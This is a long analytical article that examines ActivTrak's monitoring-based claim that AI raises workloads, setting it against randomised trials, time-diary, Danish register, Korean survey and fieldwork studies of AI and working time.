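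Thinking is especially relevant here because a chatbot can do some of it. In discussing the decline in focused work, ActivTrak's March report suggests that AI may be "absorbing the cognitive load that focus time used to carry". If so, AI has made part of the job easier, and the statement that AI does not reduce workloads needs a large exception.

The software also doesn't record how difficult or useful a piece of work was. Ten minutes spent on an email that settles a contract dispute count the same as ten minutes on one nobody needed.

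Counting tasks doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Kantor and Sundaram described hospice chaplains at Allina Health, a Minnesota nonprofit, who had to earn "productivity points". A visit to a dying patient could earn as little as one point, a funeral earned one and three-quarters, and a phone call to grieving relatives earned a quarter of a point. One chaplain, Heather Thonvold, admitted to making "spiritual care drive-bys", in which a brief word with the nurse of a sleeping patient counted as a visit. These visits would have raised the points total whether or not they helped anyone. Allina called the project a success and reported more balanced workloads and higher patient satisfaction.

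### Phone calls that become emails

Work can also appear to grow when it moves onto the computer. Suppose a claims assessor phones five repair shops a day, for eight minutes each, and spends another 30 minutes on email. After she adopts AI, she emails the shops instead, using a chatbot to draft her questions, and spends six minutes on each shop.

| Minutes a day | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
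| Email | 30 | 60 | +100% |
| Phone calls | 40 | 0 | −100% |
| Total communication | 70 | 60 | −14% |

Suppose that after a worker starts using AI, her email time doubles but her total time communicating, including calls, falls by ten minutes. ActivTrak would record an increase in email time close to the 104% it published, even though AI had saved her time. This example ignores the few minutes of each call that the software might attribute to an open window.

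This could happen without AI too, for example when someone starts working from home and messages colleagues instead of walking over to their desks. It probably can't explain the whole increase for people who already used email heavily, since someone who started with an hour a day would have to replace more than an hour of calls and conversations. But unlike most other explanations for the increase, it doesn't involve more communication.

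### When researchers also counted output

Two studies recorded both what people did on their computers and what work they finished. Neither tested ActivTrak's finding, but both show how much activity and output can diverge.

*Work from Home & Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2022) followed 10,384 employees of HCL Technologies, an Indian IT services company, from April 2019 to August 2020. The company had everyone work from home starting in March 2020. Its monitoring software, Sapience, worked much like ActivTrak's and counted meetings in the Outlook calendar, including face-to-face ones.

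The researchers measured output against the company's own monthly targets. A software engineer's target might be a number of completed pieces of code that met standards for errors, speed and function. A score of 100 meant the employee had met the target exactly. According to the company's executives, the targets did not change when people started working from home.

Recorded work rose by 1.6 or 2.1 hours a day, depending on how the researchers adjusted for trends over time. That is 31% to 42% more than the starting average of about 5.1 hours (own calculation). Average output went from 100.8 to 100.3. The researchers estimated that output per hour fell by 8% to 19%.

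They also had Microsoft records for 914 of the employees, who sent about 17% more emails after the move, spent more time in meetings and had fewer uninterrupted hours. ActivTrak also reported more email and less focused time after AI adoption. At HCL, people were doing the same assigned work less efficiently, and Gibbs and colleagues attributed much of the loss to the difficulty of coordinating remotely. An analyst who had only the Sapience hours could have concluded that the employees' workload had grown by a third.

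The researchers considered whether the extra hours came from office conversations that had moved online. They concluded that this explained at most a small part of the increase. One reason was that the time between employees' first and last activity each day had also grown, from 7.64 hours to 9.17. ActivTrak could have made the same check for its subset, since its software records the length of the workday, but it published no such figure.

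The HCL study has weaknesses too. It had no comparison group because everyone moved home at once, though recorded hours jumped in the first month at home but not earlier in the pandemic. Its output measure could also miss some gains, because people tended to stop once they reached their target, and the most common score was exactly 100.

In the second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many might have been using AI without leaving any sign of it.

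The researchers studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table gives the estimated cumulative effect of adopting all three, from the earliest stage of production to the last.

| Stage of production | Amount compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
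| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Developers produced 17 times as much code but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it, and AI had sped up these stages much less. In their model, extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. If a 1% increase in code initially raises that stage's output by 0.5%, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output by only about 26% (own calculation from their formula and estimates).

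The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. They couldn't tell whether the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

The main estimates cover only public projects and tools that developers adopted in 2022 and 2025. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and office work may have different bottlenecks from programming. Still, the increase shrank at every stage between writing code and releasing software. Time in an application comes even earlier in the process than writing code, so it is a weak guide to what people finished.

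However, the bottlenecks might partly support ActivTrak's conclusion. If AI helps one developer submit two and a half times as many changes, somebody has to review them. The reviewers' workload could grow while releases rose only slightly (own inference). Time records alone don't show whether an employee is getting more done or dealing with a large amount of other people's AI-written work.

### Working under observation

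Employees may change what they do when they know that software is counting their activity. Kraemer told Kantor and Sundaram that she sometimes did mindless busywork to accumulate clicks. Federico Mazzoli, who helped create WorkSmart and later had to work under it, said he moved the cursor "just for the sake of it" on some days. An insurance worker at UnitedHealth said managers reminded her and her colleagues to jiggle their mice during meetings and training because idle time affected their pay.

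Researchers have studied reactions to monitoring for decades. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 samples. Both report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

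| Relationship with monitoring | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |

Both analyses found that monitored people were slightly more stressed, and neither found a clear relationship between monitoring and overall performance. Ravid and colleagues found a small positive relationship, 0.11, with performance on specific tasks. When monitoring had no stated purpose, the estimate for overall performance was −0.07, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Siegel and colleagues found slightly more counterproductive behaviour under monitoring, such as working less than agreed or wasting the employer's resources.

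These small effects don't suggest that being watched could double anyone's email time. ActivTrak also monitored its subset before and after adoption, so a constant reaction to the monitoring software would cancel out. The HCL researchers made a similar argument about faked activity, since Sapience had been in use long before people started working from home. They also checked Microsoft records, which very few employees knew about, and these showed longer working hours too.

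Monitoring could still hide time that AI saves. ActivTrak's software lets an employer set a daily goal for productive hours, seven by default, and labels someone who falls far enough below it "underutilized". If AI helps an employee finish by three o'clock, she has a reason to take on more work, answer messages slowly or stay in a spreadsheet until five, because logging off would make her look underused (own inference). Workplaces that judge people by their recorded hours are therefore a poor test of whether AI could shorten those hours. ActivTrak has not published how many people in the subset had such a goal or could see their own figures.

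### The "sweet spot"

ActivTrak's main advice about how much to use AI comes from comparing groups of users in the main sample. Those who spent 7% to 10% of their hours in AI tools had the highest "productivity" of any group, at 95%. In the March report, ActivTrak describes this range as an optimal zone that few organizations have "managed toward".

The 95% appears to be what ActivTrak's glossary calls productive efficiency, which is productive time as a share of total computer time. It doesn't depend on how much work people finish or how long they work. A hypothetical employee who spends two hours at the computer, all of it in Excel, would score 100%, while one who spends eight hours in Excel and one hour reading the news would score 89%.

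The main sample as a whole also averaged 95%. Because both figures are rounded, people in the sweet spot could have scored slightly higher than everyone else, but by at most about one percentage point on average. That is roughly four minutes of a seven-hour day at the computer (own calculation, assuming both figures cover the same people and period). Some smaller groups could have scored much lower, but ActivTrak did not publish their results.

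Labels could easily create a difference of that size. If an employee moves 30 minutes of daily searching from an unclassified website to ChatGPT, and her employer has classified ChatGPT as productive, her score rises by about seven percentage points even if she finds the same answers (own calculation). People who use AI for half an hour a day may also have different jobs from those who barely use it.

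Managers who followed the advice might set a target for time in AI tools. Employees could meet it by working more slowly in ChatGPT, and their productivity score would probably stay high.

### Shorter workdays and lower burnout risk

The main sample's workday became nine minutes shorter between 2023 and 2025, and ActivTrak reported that fewer employees were overworked. It put these findings under the heading "The Workday Is Shrinking. The Workload Isn't."

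| Share of employees | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy work patterns | 66% | 75% |
| Overutilized | 12% | 7% |
| Underutilized | 22% | 18% |
| At risk of burnout | About 6% (own calculation) | 5% |
| At risk of disengagement | 19% | 23% |

All five measures are based on time. An employee is overutilized if her productive hours exceed the employer's goal by more than a set percentage, and at risk of burnout if she is overutilized for more than 75% of her time over a year. ActivTrak did not ask employees whether they were exhausted, so someone who dreads work is classed as having a healthy pattern if she records the expected hours, and someone who enjoys working late can be classed as at risk of burnout.

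The employer's settings also affect the results. If companies allowed a wider range around their goals, the shares of overutilized and underutilized employees would both fall without any change in how people worked (own inference).

Two of ActivTrak's figures are difficult to reconcile. It classifies 18% of the workforce as underutilized and 23% as at risk of disengagement, which it defines as spending more than 75% of the work year underutilized. The at-risk group alone would make more than 17% of the workforce underutilized on an average day, so the other 77% of employees would almost never have had an underutilized day (own calculation). ActivTrak may have calculated the two shares differently.

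At face value, ActivTrak's figures weaken the claim that workloads are growing. If productive time measured workload, the average workload would have risen by only 5% in two years, and the share of people with too much work would have fallen by 42%. ActivTrak also found that AI users had 9% more days in a healthy range than non-users. The company can't treat more time in email as proof of a heavier workload while disregarding its own time-based measures of overload.

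ActivTrak could answer that work has become denser instead of longer, and its figures are consistent with that. The part of the average workday outside productive time fell from 2 hours 36 minutes to 2 hours 8 minutes (own calculation). People may have taken fewer breaks, in which case work would really have intensified. But 13 of the 19 extra productive minutes were in chat and meeting software, so some of that time may have gone to conversations that used to take place in person or by phone. The change is also a trend in the main sample, so it can't show what AI contributed.

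Average productive time rose by 46% on Saturdays, to 4 hours 37 minutes, and by 58% on Sundays, to 3 hours 58 minutes. These increases appear to support the intensification claim more strongly, but the averages apparently cover only people who worked at weekends, and ActivTrak didn't publish how many did. Suppose one employee works for an hour on Saturday and another for five, so the average is three hours. If the first stops working on Saturdays, the average rises to five hours, although total Saturday work falls from six hours to five.

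In October 2026 ActivTrak reported that AI users had longer workdays than non-users. According to *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study* (Sugue, 2026), the analysis covered employees at 467 companies from April to September, and heavy users also worked 18 minutes more a day after hours. This analysis compares different people over the same months, while the shorter workdays in the March report describe a trend among all employees, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

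A longer workday on this measure doesn't necessarily mean more work. An employee who works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. and answers one message at 9 p.m. has a 12-hour workday, because the measure counts all the time between her first and last activity. She may have had a heavy day, or she may have worked slowly in the afternoon because she knew she could reply later.

### What monitoring records do well

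Activity records have advantages over surveys. Most people can't say accurately how long they spent in email last Tuesday, let alone six months ago, and they may have reasons to give a flattering answer. IZA, a labour economics institute, noted in its summary of the HCL study that employees worried about their careers during the pandemic might overstate how productive they were at home.

Software also records when things happen, such as whether the extra minutes of email came at ten in the morning or ten at night. Few employers could collect such records from many companies, but ActivTrak has them from more than a thousand in the main sample alone. The records are well suited to measuring how much time people spend in AI tools. Most AI users spent less than 1% of their hours in them, but might well have given a much higher figure in a survey.

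A survey, however, can ask about workload directly. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 American computer workers in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that 46% of AI users said they were expected to handle more work after they started using AI, and 26% put the time they saved into additional tasks. Respondents may have misjudged the cause, and Hubstaff has a commercial interest in the subject, but the first question is at least about the amount of work.

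Output is harder to measure. IZA World of Labor's *Performance measures and worker productivity* explains that no general measure captures workers' productivity, so firms choose one or more measures themselves. ActivTrak's study covered more than 23 industries, and it could not have counted insurance claims, legal contracts and construction plans on one scale.

ActivTrak could have measured output for some kinds of work. On its website, it invites customers to combine their activity records with sales data from Salesforce or HubSpot and customer support data from Zendesk. A support manager can then see how many requests the team opened and solved each week and how long each took, alongside the time spent in email and chat. ActivTrak advertises this as a way to "correlate customer service activities to business outcomes".

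The AI Insights add-on relies on time instead. In its release notes, ActivTrak promised to show whether adoption leads to "measurable productivity gains", but the first version compared only utilization and core activity efficiency. The company has since added the length of the workday and focused time, and it calls all four "productivity metrics". None of them counts completed work, so a support team that used AI to solve twice as many requests in the same hours could show no productivity gain.

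## What other studies found about AI and working time

Studies with other designs have reached different conclusions about whether AI adds to working time. In a randomised trial, employees who received an AI tool spent less time on email, and their meeting time hardly changed. American time diaries suggest that people in jobs more exposed to AI now work longer weeks, while official records in Denmark show no change in hours. Each of these studies avoids at least one of the problems with ActivTrak's study, though none replicates it.

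### Email time in a randomised trial

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds AI features to Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft tested it on 7,137 employees of 66 large companies. Each company could buy only 300 licences at the time. It recruited at least twice as many employees as it had licences for the experiment, then chose the recipients at random. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used records from Microsoft's programs to compare the employees given licences with the rest over six months.

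Because Copilot was assigned at random, promotions, busy seasons and reorganizations should have affected both groups about equally. ActivTrak's before-and-after comparison had no random assignment to balance these influences. The table gives the main results in hours and minutes a week, converted from decimal hours.

| Measure | Average before | Effect of receiving a licence | Estimated effect of regular use |
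|---|---|---|---|
| Email time in Outlook | 11 h 39 min | −1 h 17 min | −3 h 34 min |
| Email time outside working hours | 2 h 11 min | −18 min | −50 min |
| Meeting time in Teams | 5 h 13 min | +5 min, not statistically significant | +11 min, not statistically significant |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | −0.1, not statistically significant | −0.2, not statistically significant |

Receiving a licence cut email time by an average of 11% among recipients, including the tenth who never used it. With the margin of error, the fall is between 55 minutes and 1 hour 40 minutes a week (own calculations), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

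The last column shows a 31% fall in email time for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had received a licence. To get this figure, Dillon and colleagues in effect attributed the whole saving to regular users, who made up a little over a third of the group (own calculation). If occasional users also saved some time, the true effect on regular users was smaller.

In a 2026 update of the paper, the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot in the second half of the trial saved about two hours a week, or 17%, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. The average saving for everyone offered a licence hardly changed, at 1.4 hours or 12%. The users' figure probably fell because the update spreads much the same total saving over more people (own inference).

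Employees with Copilot replied to about as many conversations as before, so they seem to have done the same email work in less time. ActivTrak published no message counts that would allow the same check.

Meeting time didn't fall, although people used Copilot most in Teams. Dillon and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that employees can change how they handle email on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting.

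The trial has limits too. Microsoft makes Copilot and employs three of the paper's four authors, so it had an interest in finding that the product saves time. The companies had chosen to be early adopters. Employees without a licence could still use ChatGPT, and some got hold of Copilot anyway, so the trial measured the effect of adding one AI tool rather than the effect of AI as a whole. The main results also leave out chat and total working hours, so they can't be used to check the 145% increase in chat that ActivTrak found.

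### How Microsoft counted an hour of email

Microsoft's measure of email time is much looser than ActivTrak's. A session starts when someone opens an email and continues until 15 minutes pass without them opening another. Suppose an employee working on a spreadsheet opens five emails, 12 minutes apart, and spends one minute on each. Microsoft's rule would count all 49 minutes, from opening the first email to finishing the last, as one email session. ActivTrak's software would count five minutes of email and 44 minutes in the spreadsheet (own example).

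If she reads the same five emails together at 9:00, her session shrinks by 44 minutes, even though she spends just as long reading. Dillon and colleagues found that Copilot users did bunch their email into fewer sessions like this. The users also gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", meaning stretches of at least 30 minutes in the working day without any Outlook activity. Some of the 3 hours 34 minutes may therefore be time people already spent on other work between emails (own inference).

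*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper on the same experiment, found that Copilot saved users only about half an hour a week of reading email. Fewer interruptions are still useful, but ActivTrak's software would probably have recorded a saving closer to half an hour.

### Why email fell in one study and doubled in the other

Even a saving of half an hour is very different from a 104% increase. People in the Microsoft trial initially spent 11 hours 39 minutes a week on email, or about 2 hours 20 minutes a working day. A 104% increase would have raised that to 4 hours 45 minutes a day (own calculation). Either ActivTrak's users must have started with much less email, or the 104% must not be a change in average minutes. The session rule makes the Microsoft figure larger than the one ActivTrak's software would have recorded, but it doesn't explain how email time could double.

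Copilot works inside Outlook, where it can summarize a long exchange or draft a reply. ActivTrak's software probably detected mainly standalone AI such as ChatGPT, which is less convenient for handling email. This could explain why ActivTrak's users didn't see a similar time saving, but not why they spent twice as long on email, unless ChatGPT led them to start many more email conversations.

Colleagues' use of AI might explain more of the gap. If a whole company starts using AI, everyone may have more to read. In the trial, the typical employee with Copilot had one close colleague who also had it, so few people would have been receiving messages written with it. Dillon and colleagues found no sign of this effect among employees who had an above-average share of close colleagues with Copilot. They saved 1 hour 26 minutes a week on email, compared with 1 hour 10 minutes for the rest, a difference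 that could be due to chance. But even in their group, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, so a company-wide effect could still exist.

Improvements in AI can explain only part of the difference, because the adoption dates in ActivTrak's subset must fall between mid-2023 and mid-2025, a period that overlaps with the trial.

The biggest difference between the studies is how people came to use AI. The trial selected them by lottery, while ActivTrak's users or their employers chose when to start. Extra email from a new job or a busy period could therefore count towards ActivTrak's increase, but it would largely cancel out in the trial. The timing of adoption and the way ActivTrak calculated its percentages seem likelier to explain the gap than any difference between Copilot and ChatGPT (own assessment).

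### Working weeks in time diaries

Neither Microsoft's records nor ActivTrak's capture a whole day's work. Time diaries come closer, because people also report phone calls, in-person meetings and work on paper. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the American Time Use Survey, in which interviewers ask each participant to account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks. Its sample of 124,385 people surveyed from 2004 to 2023 excludes the technology industry, because the researchers wanted to study people who use AI rather than build it.

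The survey has no questions about AI, so the researchers scored each occupation by how many of its tasks ChatGPT could help with, then compared how working time changed between 2022 and 2023 across occupations. An occupation at the 75th percentile of these scores gained 3.75 hours of work a week relative to one at the 25th percentile, or 10.7% of the average working week in the sample. Leisure fell by about the same amount.

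This result is closer to ActivTrak's conclusion than that of any other large study, but the effect is implausibly large for a tool that was a year old. Suppose AI use in 2023 was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation. If AI affected only its users, each additional user would have had to work 12.5 more hours a week to produce an average difference of 3.75 hours (own calculation). Even 30 points is a high estimate, since Gallup found that only 28% of employees in remote-capable jobs were using AI in the second quarter of 2023.

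Something else may have changed in those occupations in 2023. The researchers allowed for differences between industries and between states in each year, but an event that affected, say, analysts more than receptionists in the same industry could still distort the result. The survey also interviews different people every year, so the researchers could not compare the same person's working time before and after.

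Over the whole period from 2004 to 2023, the equivalent difference was 2.25 hours a week, or 1.15 hours when the researchers compared each occupation only with itself at other times. For this analysis, they measured exposure by matching job descriptions with AI patents. The early patents they cite as important include handwriting annotation and automatic text completion, so the long-run figures cover several generations of software, not just chatbots.

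Jiang and colleagues also looked for reasons for the longer working time. Layoffs didn't seem to be one, because employment in the exposed occupations had not fallen in a way that would leave the remaining staff with more to do. Monitoring may have contributed, because after the pandemic sent people home in 2020, working time rose more in remote-capable occupations that were more exposed to AI monitoring technology. Monitoring can't directly explain ActivTrak's results, because the company monitored its users both before and after they adopted AI.

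### Recorded hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, identified individual AI users in Denmark and tracked their hours. They surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in one of 11 occupations where chatbots are likely to be useful, including accounting, teaching, law, marketing and software development. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, which go back well before ChatGPT.

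Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users in the same occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Two years later, users' hours had not changed relative to non-users'. The margin of error rules out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week (own calculation). The researchers also found no effect on the earnings of people who used chatbots every day or who reported saving more than an hour a day.

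Unlike ActivTrak, they used the release of ChatGPT as the dividing line for everyone, because the survey didn't record when each person started using AI. They added that an exact date might not have helped much, since people usually increase their use gradually. Gradual adoption would also make ActivTrak's sharp division between "before" and "after" hard to interpret, whatever rule it used to set the date.

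The study's main weakness here is its measure of hours, which comes from employers' reports to the tax authorities. If an employer reports a salaried lawyer's contracted hours, an extra hour of email at home every evening won't appear (own inference). The result is strong evidence against a large change in paid hours, but weaker evidence about unpaid hours.

Unchanged hours also don't rule out a doubling of email time, if the extra email replaced phone calls, meetings in person or breaks.

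### Where the saved time goes

If AI saves time and hours stay the same, people must be filling the saved time with something. An earlier version of the Danish study found that users saved 2.8% of their working time on average, according to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*. If they had all worked that much less and employers had recorded it, the drop would have been large enough for the later version to detect (own inference).

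In Humlum and Vestergaard's 2024 survey, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure time. People could give more than one answer.

The survey also asked about workload, which ActivTrak's software can't measure. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users said AI had given them additional work. Slightly more users reported new tasks than reported more of their existing ones. New tasks were about twice as common where employers promoted AI. They included checking what a chatbot had written, drafting rules for its use and, for teachers, detecting homework that pupils had not written themselves. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI.

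These answers partly support ActivTrak's findings. For most Danish users, other tasks took up the time they had saved. But only a minority reported a heavier workload, and their recorded hours didn't rise.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) used a representative survey of South Korean workers for the Bank of Korea. It found that 51.8% used generative AI for work and that this reduced working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week (own calculation). Workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more. Suh and Oh concluded that they mostly spent the saved time on leisure during working hours.

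The two surveys covered different jobs and relied on people's own estimates, so the contrast may not reflect a real difference between Danes and Koreans. Danish employees may also be reluctant to report taking longer breaks. In either country, an employee who finishes her work early but stays at her desk would have the same official hours as before. ActivTrak's software might record her spare time as time on a news site, as inactivity, or as more time in an email window she checks occasionally (own inference).

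### More work in the same day

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the Haas business school at Berkeley, studied workload by watching people work at an American technology company with about 200 employees. Over eight months, Ye regularly visited the company, sat in on meetings and did more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Ye told Laura Counts of the school that the researchers had not set out to test whether AI increases work, and that the pattern emerged as they observed and talked to people.

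Ye described three forms of intensification:

- **Wider jobs.** Employees took on tasks that would once have belonged to a colleague, or that nobody would have attempted.
- **Fewer pauses.** They sent prompts to AI tools at lunch, just before meetings or in the evening, when they would previously have stopped.
- **More things at once.** They left AI running in the background while they reviewed code, wrote documents or sat in meetings.

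People often enjoyed this at the time, but looking back over longer periods, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. Ye suggested that employers' expectations could then rise, so that extra effort that began as voluntary became the norm.

The fieldwork best explains how AI could increase someone's workload without a manager asking for more. ActivTrak's records would capture only some of that increase. Prompts sent at lunch would add a few minutes of activity, and rapid switching might appear as multitasking. An employee who took over part of a designer's job might work the same total hours as before, and her record would not show whose work she was doing (own inference).

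However, Ranganathan and Ye studied one small technology company, where people may be unusually keen on AI and freer to choose their own tasks than claims handlers or payroll clerks. They had no comparison group and published no count of hours. A growing company can also give people broader jobs and more evening work without AI. In the Harvard Business Review article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* (2026), they called the research "in-progress". Their study shows that work intensification happens in at least one workplace, but not how common it is or how much time it adds.

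*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found a similar pattern, again at one company, among 802 software developers whose employer had told them to double their output with AI. The researchers used the times at which developers saved code, submitted changes and reviewed one another's work. After adopting AI, developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1. The time between their first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

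The researchers warned that these figures overstate any increase in working hours, because a developer who submits more changes leaves more timestamps. For example, a developer who works from 9:00 to 17:30 and saves code at 11:00 and 15:00 has a recorded day of four hours. If she also saves code at 10:00 and 17:00 when using AI, her recorded day grows to seven hours, although she still arrives and leaves at the same times (own example).

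By April 2026, developers were submitting 59% more changes on each active day and had 13% more active days, so the extra days explain at most about a fifth of the total increase in output. This fits the Berkeley account of a denser day better than it fits a large increase in hours. However, the demand for double the output could by itself have caused some of the extra evening work, and the study can't show what effect AI would have had without that demand.

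### ActivTrak's comparison of users and non-users in 2026

ActivTrak's own later research also points to a smaller effect than its March report did. In its mid-2026 study of 120,620 employees at 1,009 organizations, AI users averaged 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time a day, 17 minutes more than non-users.

Unlike the March comparison, which followed the same people across two periods, this one compared AI users with non-users in the same period. This avoids the problem of comparing opposite seasons, but differences between the two groups' jobs could produce the gap even if AI changes nothing.

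Altemus pointed out that the 17-minute gap stayed about the same for three quarters and took this as proof that the efficiency gains were "structural rather than temporary". A stable gap rules out a brief burst of enthusiasm in those months, but a permanent difference between two kinds of job would also produce a stable gap.

In the Danish study, chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than similar non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard found in earlier records that the whole difference had existed before ChatGPT, so chatbot use had not caused it. ActivTrak could make a similar check by publishing how much productive time its 2026 AI users had before they started using AI.

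Its claim about shorter workdays rests on comparing two groups of users. People in stage 2, who use AI regularly for particular tasks, had an average "workday span" of 7 hours 5 minutes, while those in stage 3, who use it most, averaged 6 hours 46 minutes. Altemus presented AI as the cause of the difference, but ActivTrak wrote in its press release only that deep integration "may correlate with work efficiency".

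Besides possible differences in their jobs, there are at least four reasons to doubt that AI shortened these people's days.

ActivTrak sorts people into stages partly by the share of their time they spend in AI tools, and stage 3 requires more than 10%. An employee who uses AI for 40 minutes a day passes that threshold if she works six and a half hours, but not if she works seven. People with shorter days are therefore more likely to be placed in stage 3, even if AI has no effect on when they finish (own calculation).

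Stage 3 membership also changed quickly, even though ActivTrak followed the same 120,620 people throughout. It grew from 1,739 people to 2,369 in one quarter, and only about 70% of the earlier members stayed. Nearly half of those in stage 3 in the second quarter must therefore not have been in it the quarter before (own calculation).

Altemus gave no workday span for non-users or for people who use AI only occasionally, so stage 3 users could have shorter days than stage 2 users but longer days than people who don't use AI. In October, ActivTrak reported that heavy users in another sample had longer workdays than non-users.

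Finally, it is unclear what ActivTrak meant by "workday span". In the March report, the average workday in 2025 lasted 8 hours 44 minutes from first activity to last, and about two hours of that was not productive time. If stage 2 users' productive time matched the average for AI users, a span of 7 hours 5 minutes would leave them only about half an hour for lunch, breaks and everything else. That span is much closer to the main sample's total computer time of about 6 hours 57 minutes. "Workday span" may therefore mean time at the computer, in which case stage 3 users spent less time at their screens but did not necessarily finish work earlier (own inference).

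Two people at ActivTrak read the same results in opposite ways. The company counts a day as healthy if it has four to nine productive hours. By this measure, 75% of stage 2 users' time was healthy, compared with 69.4% for stage 3 and 69.2% for non-users. Altemus took the stage 3 figure as a sign that its users were "working smarter". Farris, the chief executive, took the drop from stage 2 as a warning that the drawbacks of the deepest AI use might outweigh its benefits. Neither reading is well supported, because a day can fall outside the healthy range for having too many or too few productive hours, and ActivTrak did not say which was more common in stage 3.

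The company already has the records for a better test. It could compare the change in hours for people who moved from stage 1 to stage 2 between two quarters with the change for similar people who stayed in stage 1.

### The results side by side

The table includes ActivTrak's March figures for comparison.

| Study | Design | Measure | Direction of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivTrak, March 2026 | Same 10,584 people before and after adopting AI; no comparison group for these figures | Time in work applications | Email and chat more than doubled; no category fell |
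| Dillon and colleagues | Random assignment of Copilot among 7,137 people at 66 companies | Email sessions and meeting time in Microsoft's records | Email down; meetings unchanged |
| Jiang and colleagues | Occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT; different people each year | Working time in one-day diaries | Up |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbot users and non-users in 11 Danish occupations, before and after ChatGPT | Hours in official records | No change |
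| Suh and Oh | Representative survey of South Korean workers | Workers' own estimates of time saved | Down, mostly taken as leisure at work |
| Ranganathan and Ye | Eight months of observation and interviews at one company | Observed and described work; no count of hours | More work, at a faster pace and over more of the day |
| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | Same developers before and after adopting AI, at one company that demanded double the output | Times of recorded coding activity | Slightly longer days, overstated by the measure; much faster pace |
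| Altemus, mid-2026 | AI users and non-users in the same months, 120,620 people | Productive time and "workday span" | Users 17 minutes above non-users; heaviest users below moderate users |
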